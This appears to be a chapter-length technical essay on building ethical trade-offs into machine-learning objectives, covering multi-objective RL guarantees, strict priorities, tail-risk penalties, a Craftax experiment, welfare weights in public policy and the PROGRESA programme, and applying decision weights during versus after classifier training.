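A fixed weight can be enough if the policy requires the least possible harm. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves this for a broad class of problems. Its agent receives two kinds of ethical reward, a negative one for violating norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. The paper calls a decision rule ethical if it achieves the best possible value on both. An ethical rule is "ethical-optimal" if it does best among the ethical rules at the agent's own task.

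They prove that if at least one ethical decision rule exists, some weight on the ethical rewards makes every optimal decision rule ethical-optimal. An unethical rule that is optimal at the current weight has a lower ethical value than some ethical rule, so raising the weight must eventually make it the worse of the two. There are finitely many such rules to eliminate, so the designer can choose a weight large enough to eliminate them all. Some rule must still be optimal at that weight, so it has to be an ethical one.

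In the civility game, three decision rules matter. The table gives the value of each one from the start of the game:

| Decision rule | Own task | Violations | Praiseworthy acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
| Avoid throwing it at the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

Throwing the rubbish at the other agent scores 4.67 − 10 × weight, which drops below 2.27 once the weight exceeds 0.24. Using the bin scores 0.59 + 2.4 × weight, which rises above 2.27 once the weight exceeds 0.7. Any weight above 0.7 therefore makes the bin the best choice. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with such a weight, and it learned to use the bin.

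The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and actions and that the decision rule stays the same over time. It also assumes that the ethical rewards are already right, because it covers only how to combine them with the task. Finally, an ethical decision rule must exist, meaning one that is best on both norm compliance and praise. If the agent could earn the most praise only by violating a norm, no such rule would exist and the guarantee would not hold.

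The theorem is consistent with the failure to select B. If harm is the only ethical measure, C is the ethical option because it does no harm, and any weight above 1.5 selects it. A large weight can enforce the lowest achievable harm but not a limit of 2 units.

A sufficient weight can be hard to find. The team's algorithm first works out which decision rules are best at different weights, which is feasible in a small game that someone can model completely. In a large environment, engineers usually have to guess. They could choose a very large weight to be safe, but that may destabilise training in the same way as a multiplier that has grown too large.

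Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez later extended the guarantee to environments with several learning agents. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several moral values ranked by priority. Its example is a self-driving vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how these values are ranked, so the guarantee is relative to a ranking that someone has to choose.

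### Strict priorities

A strict priority gets the same result without a weight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tests both methods on an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man. The agent has a duty to be benevolent, and its rules state that eating a person isn't benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, a theorem prover checks whether these rules forbid the agent's action, and the agent gets a fixed punishment if they do.

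The strict-priority method keeps two running estimates for every action, one of future punishments and one of future game points. The designer also sets a threshold, and the agent treats all punishment estimates that meet it as equally good. The agent then chooses in two steps:

1. Keep only the actions with the best punishment estimate, after applying the threshold.
2. Among those, take the action with the most expected game points.

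Extra game points cannot make up for a worse result at the first step. Neufeld proves that, with a threshold of zero punishment, this procedure gives an ethical-optimal decision rule if an ethical one exists. The size of the punishment makes no difference, because doubling it doubles every estimate and leaves their order unchanged. Under a weighted penalty, the punishment is multiplied by the weight, so the designer still has to make the product large enough.

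Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games on a small grid with one ghost and tested it on 1,000 more. Eating the ghost was worth 200 points and winning was worth 500. An agent with no ethical training ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. The weighted agent and the strict-priority agent behaved identically, each averaging 0.142.

That is a large reduction, but it is well short of zero. Another of Neufeld's tests suggests that the agents could have avoided more ghosts. When a separate program blocked forbidden actions during play, the same trained agents ate only 0.001 ghosts per game, won more often and scored slightly higher, so a better decision rule existed that training had not found. "Ethical" in these theorems means committing the fewest violations achievable, which may be more than zero. The theorems apply to optimal decision rules, and a trained system may not have one.

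Blocking forbidden actions was a poor substitute for ethical training. When the program blocked those actions, an agent without ethical training ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that takes a private road and is stopped at the gate. If the rule had been built into the car's route planning, it would have taken another route.

A strict priority also differs from a constraint when no option meets the limit. Suppose that only A and B are available and the limit is 1. The constraint then has no solution, while a strict priority picks B because it exceeds the limit by less. This makes strict priorities useful in emergencies, provided that the measure of harm can distinguish serious violations from minor ones. Neufeld's measure couldn't always do this. Some duties apply only after someone has broken another, such as the duty to repair damage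 one has caused. Neufeld shows that the method can punish the agent equally whether or not it meets the second duty.

A threshold above zero limits only the average harm, because the agent's estimates are averages over possible futures. An action with an even chance of causing 4 units of harm or none gets the same estimate as one that always causes 2. A designer who wants to limit harm in every case has to build that limit into the quantity the agent ranks.

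### Curved penalties and tail terms

A designer who thinks large harms are disproportionately bad, but has no particular limit in mind, can penalize the square of the harm in each case. Ten cases with 1 unit of harm each then add up to a penalty of 10, while a single case with 10 units has a penalty of 100.

A squared penalty can also select the moderate option, B. With a weight of 0.4, A scores 10 − 0.4 × 16 = 3.6, B scores 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and C scores 4. Any weight between one third and one half also selects B. Alternating between A and C scores 3.8 on average, which is less than B, but only if the designer squares the harm in each case before averaging. If the formula squares the average harm instead, alternating scores 7 − 0.4 × 4 = 5.4 and beats B.

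*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas) compares several curves with a thresholded strict priority in small grid worlds. In one world, an agent carries bottles and may drop and break them. In another, it can save time by leaving doors open. One curve grows exponentially for losses and only logarithmically for gains, and agents that used it learned faster than agents with the strict priority.

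Smith and colleagues prefer curves partly because the right threshold may be impossible to know in advance. They also worry that a system with dozens of objectives may do nothing if it always protects the worst-performing one, because almost any action makes at least one objective slightly worse.

However, squaring harms gives small ones very little weight. A harm of 0.1 becomes 0.01 when squared, so a modest gain in return can outweigh it every time. That is sensible for minor delays but unsuitable for a rule against taking small bribes.

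A curve can also be applied when the ethical loss is a shortfall from the best available option. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, calculate this shortfall for each social group, raise it to a power, and average the results over the population. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and higher powers give more weight to the groups with the largest shortfalls.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu apply this to a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. A trial found that mentoring improved job prospects for those from the poorest backgrounds and harmed them for those who were somewhat better off. They imagine a planner who can't select by background, perhaps because the law forbids it, and can only decide what share of the adolescents to mentor.

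| Power | Best share to mentor | Shortfall, poorest group | Shortfall, better-off group | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The higher powers make the two groups' shortfalls more equal and the average worse. Whether this is fairer depends on whether the planner compares groups or individuals. When the planner mentors 88% of adolescents, the poorest group's shortfall of 0.08 is an average over the whole group. If everyone in the group would benefit equally from mentoring, the 12% who miss out each lose about 0.67 and the others lose nothing. Squaring each person's shortfall before averaging would again make it best to mentor everyone. Kitagawa and colleagues measure inequality between groups, so a planner who cares about individuals would need a different loss.

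A tail term looks directly at the worst cases. The most common version is the average harm over some worst share of them, such as the worst tenth, which gives the worst-decile mean. If 90 cases out of 100 involve no harm and 10 involve 4 units each, the overall average is 0.4 and the worst-decile mean is 4. Optimisers usually calculate it with this formula:

tail average = the lowest value, over all cut-offs, of: cut-off + (average of harm above the cut-off) ÷ (worst share)

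In the example, a cut-off of 0 gives 0 + 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and a cut-off of 4 gives 4 + 0 = 4. No other cut-off gives less. The formula lets a program minimise the tail average without first sorting the cases.

Adding a weighted tail term doesn't select option B. If the system always makes the same choice, every case has the same harm, so the tail average equals that harm and the scores match those under a plain weighted penalty. A limit of 2 on the worst-decile mean does select B, because alternating between A and C gives a worst-decile mean of 4.

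*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* proposes a tail term based on moral scores. Each case gets a score for consequences, intentions and principles, with weights for the three corresponding schools of ethics, and the term covers the cases with the lowest scores:

total loss = prediction error + weight × Expected Moral Shortfall

As printed, the shortfall formula adds the cut-off. It should subtract it, because low scores are bad, unlike low harms. The result can therefore fall without limit as the cut-off falls, so it has no minimum. The formula also divides by 1 − θ, where θ sets how many cases count as the worst, but one experiment uses θ = 1, which would mean dividing by zero. The moral scores are calculated from data about the applicants before training, so the printed term doesn't depend on the network's decisions, and it is unclear how it would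 change them.

The experiments used data on 770 university applicants and 32,582 loan applications. On the admissions data, accuracy was 98.3% without the moral term, 97.4% with θ at 0.05, 94.1% at 0.08 and 58.2% at 1. Overriding the network's decisions with a moral rule gave 57.9%. The tables show how much accuracy the method loses, but not whether the worst cases improved. The idea of a tail term is sound, but there is little evidence for this version of it.

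### The Craftax experiment

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues compared several of these forms in Craftax, the survival game whose ethical penalties served as an early example, using three dilemmas. "No Killing" and "Sustainability" are the rules about harmless creatures and wood from that example. "Proportional Force" counts killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away as a violation.

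They trained agents in four ways:

- A fixed penalty of 10 points per violation. In some versions, the episode also ended at the first or the fourth violation.
- A weighted sum of the game score and the penalty, with five different weights.
- A Lagrangian limit on the average number of violations per episode, set at 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.
- A budget for each episode, which cuts off credit for the game score once the agent exceeds it.

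The per-episode budget uses this formula:

episode score = gate × return − charge × violations

The gate is a smooth switch that is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. Suppose an agent has a return of 34, a budget of one violation and a penalty of 1 per violation. After one violation, the gate is about 0.998 and the score is roughly 33. After two, the gate is about 0.002 and the score is roughly −2. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score since the previous step. The agent also receives its running totals as input, so its actions can depend on how close it is to the budget.

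The team trained agents in 183 runs of a billion game steps each, with three random seeds per setting. It then tested every agent in the same version of the game, where a detector counted each violation but never penalized the agent or ended the episode. Each setting had about 2,400 test episodes.

In two of the dilemmas, the agent had a real incentive to behave unethically. An agent with no ethical training had an average return of 37.1 on No Killing and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. On Sustainability, it exceeded the wood limit by about five units. Every method lost between 5 and 6 points of return when it reduced violations to almost nothing. All four methods lay along the same curve of average return against average violations.

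Averages could not have separated the methods. An agent's average return and average number of violations are both sums over its actions, with each action counted according to how often the agent takes it. A weighted sum of the two can therefore reach any point on the curve of best averages if someone finds the right weight. If a method appeared to beat the weighted sum on this graph, the team had probably tuned the weights badly. But agents with the same average can behave very differently. If one agent commits one violation in every episode and another commits ten in every tenth episode, both average 1, but their worst-decile means are 1 and 10.

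Singh and colleagues therefore compared agents with similar returns on No Killing and looked at their worst episodes:

| Method | Average return | Worst-decile mean of violations | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

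The per-episode budget worked as intended, without lowering average return compared with the Lagrangian method. The weighted-sum agent's slightly higher return puts it at a disadvantage in a comparison of violations, because the methods share one curve along which violations rise with return. Singh and colleagues instead describe the comparison as generous to that agent because of its higher return. The weighted-sum agent committed about 3.0 violations per 1,000 steps, against 1.7 for the budget agent and 1.6 for the Lagrangian, so some of its worse tail comes from having more violations overall.

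The budget and Lagrangian agents are better matched, and the difference between them is small, probably because most of the benefit of killing on No Killing comes from the first kill. When the team raised the budget from one kill to two and then four, the average return fell slightly, from 34.2 to 33.2.

The gap was wider for sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the worst-decile mean was 1.14 for the budget agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The budget agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. This evidence is weaker in other ways. One training run collapsed, and agents seldom used the budget because the penalty for using it was nearly as large as the benefit.

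To check whether the budget agent did better only because it could see its running totals, the team gave the same information to agents that used a weighted sum. These agents' worst episodes were still about as bad as those of ordinary weighted-sum agents with similar returns. This suggests that the budget agent did better because of its objective.

Proportional Force did not show how well the methods restrain an agent, because even the agent without ethical training almost never attacked from a distance. Distance is also a poor measure of threat, since an archer can be dangerous from more than five tiles away. The dilemma did expose a risk in learning the scoring formula from examples. The team fitted one version to records of past episodes, and in this dilemma no recorded episode had more than one violation. At high returns, the fitted formula rated three violations as better than one.

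The paper is a preprint under review, and all its results come from one game with three seeds per setting. Its two tables also give different figures for how often the budget agent killed anything on No Killing, 48% of episodes in one and 56% in the other. On either figure, the agent used its allowance about half the time. The team had deliberately set the penalty for the first kill below what the kill was worth to the agent, so the agent was complying with a policy that permits one killing per episode.

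The choice of form matters much less if the policy permits no killing at all. The strict version of the budget returned 30.9 with almost no violations. The ordinary fixed penalty, without ending episodes early, returned 31.8 with at least one violation in about 1% of episodes. This fits the theorem about large enough weights, since farming is an ethical alternative under No Killing and the 10-point penalty is far more than a kill is worth.

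## Setting the weights and deciding when to apply them

A weighted penalty needs a weight, and most of the alternatives need a limit, a power or a ranking. Mathematics can't determine these, so someone has to decide how much travel time a unit of harm is worth, or how much more a benefit counts if it goes to a poor household. Economists use numbers called welfare weights to compare benefits to different people. If a household has a weight of 2, £1 of benefit to it adds as much to the total as £2 of benefit to a household with a weight of 1.

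An authority can state the weights in advance, researchers can ask people for them, or analysts can infer them from an organisation's past decisions. These methods can produce quite different weights for the same programme.

### Weights stated by an authority

British officials use the UK government's guide, *The Green Book (2026)*, to compare the costs, benefits and risks of options for public spending. The guide doesn't set the government's objectives. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, officials get firmer guidance in the 2026 edition to examine how a project affects different groups and to use distributional weighting where relevant.

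A plain sum of benefits in pounds gives every pound the same weight, whoever receives it. Distributional weights count a pound for more when it goes to a poorer person, because an extra pound is worth more to someone who has few of them. How much more depends on a number called the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption. At an elasticity of 1, doubling someone's income halves the value to them of an extra pound, and at higher elasticities the value falls faster. A common way to turn this into a weight is:

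welfare weight = (reference income ÷ recipient's income) ^ elasticity

The British government already uses an elasticity for a related purpose, comparing benefits today with benefits to people in the future, who will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0. It also lists published estimates of 1.3, from Layard and colleagues, and 1.5, from Groom and Maddison.

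Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two bus schemes. The northern scheme brings £10 million of benefits to households on half the reference income, and the southern scheme brings £22 million to households on the reference income. The southern households have a weight of 1 at any elasticity.

| Elasticity | Weight on northern households | Weighted benefit, north | Weighted benefit, south | Choice |
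|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | £10m | £22m | South |
| 1.0 | 2 | £20m | £22m | South |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | £24.6m | £22m | North |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | £28.3m | £22m | North |

The preferred scheme changes at an elasticity of about 1.14, well inside the range of published figures. An official who uses 1.0 instead of 1.3 is therefore choosing the southern scheme, even if the decision seems technical.

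A stated rule is attractive because anyone can redo the calculation and object to it. But this rule uses only income, so it gives a disabled person and a healthy person on the same income the same weight. It also rests on an ethical assumption that no estimate of elasticity can support, because the elasticity describes how much use people get from money. Someone who thinks the poor have a stronger claim to help, beyond the greater use they would get from it, would want steeper weights than any in the table.

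Such a rule is also difficult to transfer from a ministry to a machine. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* reports that the new edition treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single headline figure decides. Officials are supposed to consider unpriced risks and effects alongside the weighted sum. A system that minimises a loss uses only the sum, so it ignores anything an official would have handled by judgement unless someone gives it a number.

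### Weights elicited from people

In *What Do Policies Value?* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight study PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme that Mexico's federal government began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they visited the doctor regularly or kept their children in school. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions.

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents about which households should get such help first. They used price lists, a series of choices in which one option gets steadily better. The point at which a person switches to that option shows the trade-off they would accept. Someone who is indifferent between giving 100 pesos to an indigenous household and 107 pesos to an otherwise identical non-indigenous household gives the indigenous one a weight of 1.07.

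The median answers implied a weight about 7% higher for indigenous households and about 6% lower for households whose head had finished middle school. The researchers also asked residents how parents would choose between cash and better health or schooling for their children, and how society should value those outcomes compared with how parents value them. On average, residents wanted society to value children's health more than they expected parents to.

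Because the residents were judging other households, they had less reason to exaggerate than people who report how much a decision matters to themselves. But their answers don't establish whether they wanted to favour the poor at all, because the 95% confidence interval for the weight on income runs from a clear preference for poorer households to a mild preference for richer ones. A median also hides disagreement, such as when half of a population wants to double a group's weight and the other half wants no change.

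The survey also didn't fix the overall scale of the weights on consumption, health and schooling, so the researchers scaled them to match the average size of the weights they had inferred from the programme. Someone building a loss from the survey can therefore learn how residents valued health relative to schooling, but not how much either should count against the value of handing over the money.

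### Weights inferred from past decisions

Suppose an agency helps household P before household Q. If the help is worth 2 to P and 5 to Q, this choice makes sense only if P's weight is more than 2.5 times Q's. If the help is worth 5 to P and 2 to Q, the choice makes sense as long as P's weight is more than 0.4 times Q's. We therefore can't tell from the order alone whether the agency favours P or expects P to benefit more.

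Björkegren and colleagues separate the two explanations by estimating the benefits first. They then look for the weights that make the agency's whole ranking most likely, and allow for some random error in it. In their model:

value of helping a household = welfare weight × (base value + sum over outcomes of outcome weight × gain)

The base value is the worth of the transfer itself, regardless of its effects on the household. The outcomes are consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days.

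PROGRESA suited this method because its administrators enrolled villages at random times. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000, so researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16%, slightly reduced sick days, and hardly changed missed school days. The gain in consumption was larger for indigenous households.

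The table compares the programme's ranking of 7,767 households with the welfare weights that the ranking implies and with the residents' answers. All figures are natural logarithms, so 0 means no difference and a negative number means a lower priority or weight.

| Household characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.606 | −0.174 | +0.065 |
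| Income (per unit of log income) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | +0.116 | +0.104 | +0.015 |
| Each extra year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | +0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked well above similar households. But they gained so much from the money that equal weights would have put them higher still, with a priority of 1.987 instead of 0.606. The actual ranking therefore fits a welfare weight about 16% lower for them, with a confidence interval from 4% to 20% lower. (The paper reads the logarithm directly as a percentage and gives 17.4%.)

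The programme's implied weights have the same signs as the residents' weights for income, household size and education, but different signs for indigenous status and age. Education also counts for about eleven times as much in the programme's ranking as in the survey. Björkegren and colleagues still describe the implied weights as similar to the residents' views. Even a modest difference in weights can change a ranking greatly. A ranking built from the residents' weights would have given indigenous households a priority of 2.289. The researchers' estimates suggest that it would also have done slightly better than the real one on average consumption, sick days and missed school days.

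### How firm an inferred weight is

The negative weight on indigenous households depends on how the analyst measures a gain. The main estimate uses the logarithm of consumption, so 100 pesos is a larger gain for a household that consumes little. When Björkegren and colleagues counted consumption in plain pesos, the weight became positive. It also became positive when they used only whether each household was eligible and ignored the order within the eligible and ineligible groups.

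In both versions the weight was much smaller, relative to the other weights, than one would expect from the ranking alone. If the analyst leaves consumption out of the outcomes altogether, the implied weights again resemble the ranking. The safest reading is that the ranking exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households, if extra consumption counts as a benefit. It is uncertain whether the programme favoured them at all.

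An analyst can justify helping a poor household first by believing either that the money does more good there or that the household's good matters more. By using logarithms instead of plain pesos, the analyst attributes more of the priority to the money's effect and less to the welfare weight. The analyst has to choose between logarithms and pesos before looking at the ranking, much as the official had to choose an elasticity.

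The method also needs a characteristic that affects how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. Without one, the weights could explain any ranking on their own, and the analyst would learn nothing about how the outcomes are valued. Björkegren and colleagues assume that fine details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, play this role. That seems reasonable for PROGRESA, but such an assumption is harder to defend in other cases. If an agency favours needy households using signs of need that the analyst has left out of the weights, and needy households also spend more of the money on food, the analyst may misread the agency's concern for need as a preference for food consumption.

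Implied weights also don't show what anyone intended. PROGRESA's designers classified households as poor or not by their income per person, then built a score that predicted this classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and language. Communities reviewed the resulting lists and changed a few cases. Nobody in this process had to decide how much an indigenous household's welfare should count. When the government revised the score in 2003 to give more priority to older and smaller households, the implied weight on indigenous households rose from −0.174 to +0.062.

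The weights on outcomes match the programme's stated aims less closely. Policy documents emphasised better health and education for poor children, but in the main estimate about 55% of the programme's value comes from the transfer itself, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling. The small share for health and schooling isn't good evidence that officials were indifferent to children's education, because those estimates are imprecise and the programme had little average effect on school attendance.

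Analysts can use inferred weights to audit a programme, but using them in a new loss would repeat any mistakes in the old decisions. It may be more useful to propose a set of weights and calculate the ranking they produce. Björkegren and colleagues did this for several extreme objectives. A programme that valued only consumption would have given indigenous households far higher priority. One that valued only school attendance would have favoured richer and smaller households, which few supporters of an anti-poverty programme would accept, even if they care a lot about schooling.

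### The weights implied by a classifier

Machine-learning systems also imply welfare weights, even when their designers never considered welfare. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study classifiers that allocate something people want, such as a loan. They prove that for any loss-minimising set of decisions, there are welfare weights under which a social planner with the same budget would make the same decisions.

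The argument is easiest to follow when the planner can divide the resource. At the planner's best allocation, moving a little of the resource from one person to another can't raise the weighted total. The weight multiplied by the gain from a little more must therefore be the same for everybody, which gives:

welfare weight = constant ÷ gain from a little more of the resource

Suppose a little more credit would be worth 2 to one borrower and 5 to another, and their weights must add up to 1. The weights that justify leaving the allocation as it is are 5/7 for the first borrower and 2/7 for the second. People who would benefit a lot from more of the resource but don't get it have low implied weights.

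Rosenfeld and Xu's conclusion that accuracy gives everyone the same weight doesn't contradict this, because it rests on a different definition of benefit. They asked what would follow if people benefited from correct predictions, whereas Hu and Chen assume that people benefit from the loan. A classifier that treats everyone's errors equally can therefore imply very unequal weights when benefit is defined by what the decisions do for people.

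With yes-or-no decisions, the implied weights are less definite. If the borrower who gets the loan gains 2 from it and the rejected borrower would have gained 5, the decision implies only that the successful borrower's weight is at least 2.5 times the rejected borrower's. Hu and Chen's formula gives one of many sets of weights that fit. An analyst also has to know the gains, and Hu and Chen assume that people with the same characteristics benefit equally.

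Every such classifier has implied weights, so having them does not justify a classifier. The weights are useful because people can argue about them. A bank might readily defend a loss function that minimises defaults, but find it hard to defend giving one neighbourhood three times the welfare weight of another.

Common fairness rules don't remove this problem. Many require a classifier to have similar error rates, or similar rates of favourable decisions, across groups. Hu and Chen prove, for a standard type of classifier, that tightening such a rule can leave both groups worse off. No positive weights on the two groups could justify that change, because neither group gains from it.

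### Seeing the trade-off before choosing a weight

Few people can say in the abstract whether welfare should count for 30% or 40% of an objective. It is easier to choose between results, and an engineer can supply those by trying every weight. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, do this for organisations that care about both profit and welfare. Each candidate, which may be a person or an item such as a video, has one score for the profit it would bring and another for its effect on welfare. The system selects a candidate if:

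(1 − weight) × profit + weight × welfare ≥ 0

At a weight of 0, only profit counts, and at a weight of 1, only welfare does. Suppose a website can promote any of three videos. Video X makes a profit of 5 and does 1 unit of harm to welfare, Y makes 1 and does 4 units of harm, and Z loses 1 and does 3 units of good.

| Weight on welfare | Videos promoted | Total profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
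| Below 0.2 | X and Y | 6 | −5 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | X | 5 | −1 |
| 0.25 to 0.83 | X and Z | 4 | 2 |
| Above 0.83 | Z | −1 | 3 |

Dropping Y costs 1 unit of profit and gains 4 of welfare, adding Z costs another 1 and gains 3, and dropping X costs another 5 and gains only 1. Rolf and colleagues prove that returns always diminish like this in their setting, where the system decides on each candidate separately and can make some decisions at random. The best trade-offs then form a curve without dents, so no moderate option is passed over whatever the weights, as option B was.

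The table also shows that the exact weight may matter little. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.83 gives the same result, so a committee split between 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't need to settle on one. It would need to if the split were between 0.7 and 0.9, because the result changes above 0.83.

Rolf and colleagues applied the method to existing data on about 40,000 videos that YouTube's recommendation system had promoted, each scored for popularity and "social health". They found that the average quality of the videos could rise substantially with almost no loss of user engagement. If the scores are right, a company in that position would need to care only a little about welfare to justify a change.

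In practice, the scores are estimates. Rolf and colleagues show that the resulting loss, measured by the weighted objective, is at most:

(1 − weight) × average error in profit scores + weight × average error in welfare scores

If profit scores are off by 0.1 on average and welfare scores by 0.5, this limit is 0.14 when welfare has a weight of 0.1 and 0.46 when it has a weight of 0.9. An organisation that puts more weight on welfare depends more on the score that is usually harder to measure. The limit describes the worst case, so the real loss may be much smaller. But raising the weight on welfare is less valuable unless welfare is also measured better.

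### Weighting during training or afterwards

In this method, a model learns to predict profit and welfare separately, and the system applies the weight only when it makes a decision. Engineers more often build the weight into the model's training loss, because they expect a model trained this way to learn what matters to people.

Autor and colleagues tested that expectation on their X-ray classifier. They trained one version with the 99-to-1 weight on missed pneumonia in its loss, and another with no weights, then adjusted the second version's predictions with a formula that applies the same 99 to 1. They repeated the comparison with the heavy weight on three other findings instead of pneumonia. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

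| Heavily weighted finding | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0 |
| Infiltration (abnormal substance in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0 |

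Applying the weights after training gave a lower average weighted loss every time, even though the other version was trained to minimise that loss. For pneumonia, the worst run with weights applied afterwards (0.755) had a lower loss than the best run with weights applied during training (0.796). Each run's score is its best result on the test data at any stage of training. This overstates how well both methods perform, but there is no obvious reason it would favour either.

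The last column shows the value of the final diagnoses, where the advantage was smaller and sometimes absent. A better probability changes a diagnosis only if it moves a patient across the threshold between two diagnoses. Similarly, when the researchers working with photographs put the heavy weight on recognising cats, applying it afterwards cut the loss by 27.3% but improved decisions by only 0.10%, because the classifier already recognised nearly every cat.

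### Why weights can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a loss affects both what a classifier reports, given what it has learned, and how much it gains by learning more. Weights of 99 to 1 correct the reports but reduce the gain from learning.

With two possible outcomes, the report that minimises the weighted loss is:

weighted prediction = 99 × probability ÷ (99 × probability + 1 − probability)

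For a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.10, this is 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 0.9), or about 0.92.

| True probability of pneumonia | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

Under the 99-to-1 loss, the best predictions for a patient at 10% and a patient at 50% are almost the same, so learning to tell them apart lowers the loss very little. Suppose a classifier could learn to split a group of patients with an average probability of 30% into one half at 10% and another at 50%. Under the usual unweighted loss, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the split would lower the average loss by 0.102. Under the 99-to-1 loss, with the weights rescaled to average 1, the reduction would be only 0.008. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is about thirteen times gentler here. Making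 all the weights larger doesn't help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to compensate.

This explanation must be incomplete, because a doctor who wants to act on any probability above 1% doesn't need to tell 10% from 50% either. The weighted loss is steeper than the unweighted one at very low probabilities, where the doctor's threshold lies. Presumably a network has to learn the broad signs of pneumonia before it can make fine distinctions near 1%, and the weights slow that early stage. This fits Autor and colleagues' suggestion that weighted training might be best where the initial learning is very easy.

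The paper also considers a statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. If precision alone explained the result, the unweighted classifier should have done better even without any adjustment, but it did significantly worse than the weighted one. Leaving the weights out of training therefore helps only if someone applies them afterwards.

### Applying the weights afterwards

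With two outcomes, the adjustment amounts to moving the decision threshold. In the X-ray example, the system reports pneumonia when its predicted probability is above 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5. A classifier trained with the weights keeps its threshold at 0.5, because the training has already inflated its predicted probabilities of pneumonia. If both classifiers had learned the same things, they would flag the same patients.

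Autor and colleagues' classifiers chose among several findings, so the rule is slightly different. The system multiplies the probability of pneumonia by 99 and reports pneumonia if the result is higher than the probability of every other finding. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of pneumonia and a 40% chance of the likeliest alternative, the system reports pneumonia, because 99 × 0.005 is 0.495, which is higher than 0.4.

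Keeping the weight out of the model lets public bodies change it without retraining. If a hospital's ethics committee decides that a missed case is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital just moves the threshold to 0.02. The committee can also see the number it is responsible for. Weights inside a training loss are harder to interpret because engineers also use them for other reasons, often to keep a classifier from ignoring rare conditions. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training data, so a weight of 99 in the code could be an ethical judgement, a correction for rarity, or a mix of both.

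A visible threshold is also easy to change quietly. The hospital could raise it to save money on treatment without changing the model, so the threshold needs the same record-keeping as the model.

### When the result may not carry over

Applying weights afterwards depends on the model's probabilities being accurate, and with a threshold of 0.01, even a small error can change the decision. If a model assigns a 0.5% risk to patients whose true risk is 2%, the system will send them home. The unweighted loss rewards accurate probabilities in theory, but a real network may still be overconfident, particularly when its patients differ from those in the training data. Autor and colleagues exclude such shifts in the data and fairness requirements from their analysis.

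Their tests also used an extreme weight. If a missed case were only three times as bad as a false alarm, a true probability of 0.10 would give a weighted prediction of 0.25 instead of 0.92, and training would push the classifier much harder to keep learning. Earlier studies of classifiers with two outcomes mostly found that the stage at which the weights were applied made little difference, as long as they were applied at some point. The harm from weighted training may therefore be greatest when the weights are lopsided and there are many possible answers.

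A small model may need the weights during training. If it can't learn to recognise every condition well, the weights can direct its limited capacity towards the errors that matter most. Later adjustments can't recover a distinction the model never learned. The large networks in these experiments had less need for the weights during training.

Changing the threshold also can't correct a poorly chosen outcome. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted health-care spending, so no threshold could have made its scores a good measure of need.

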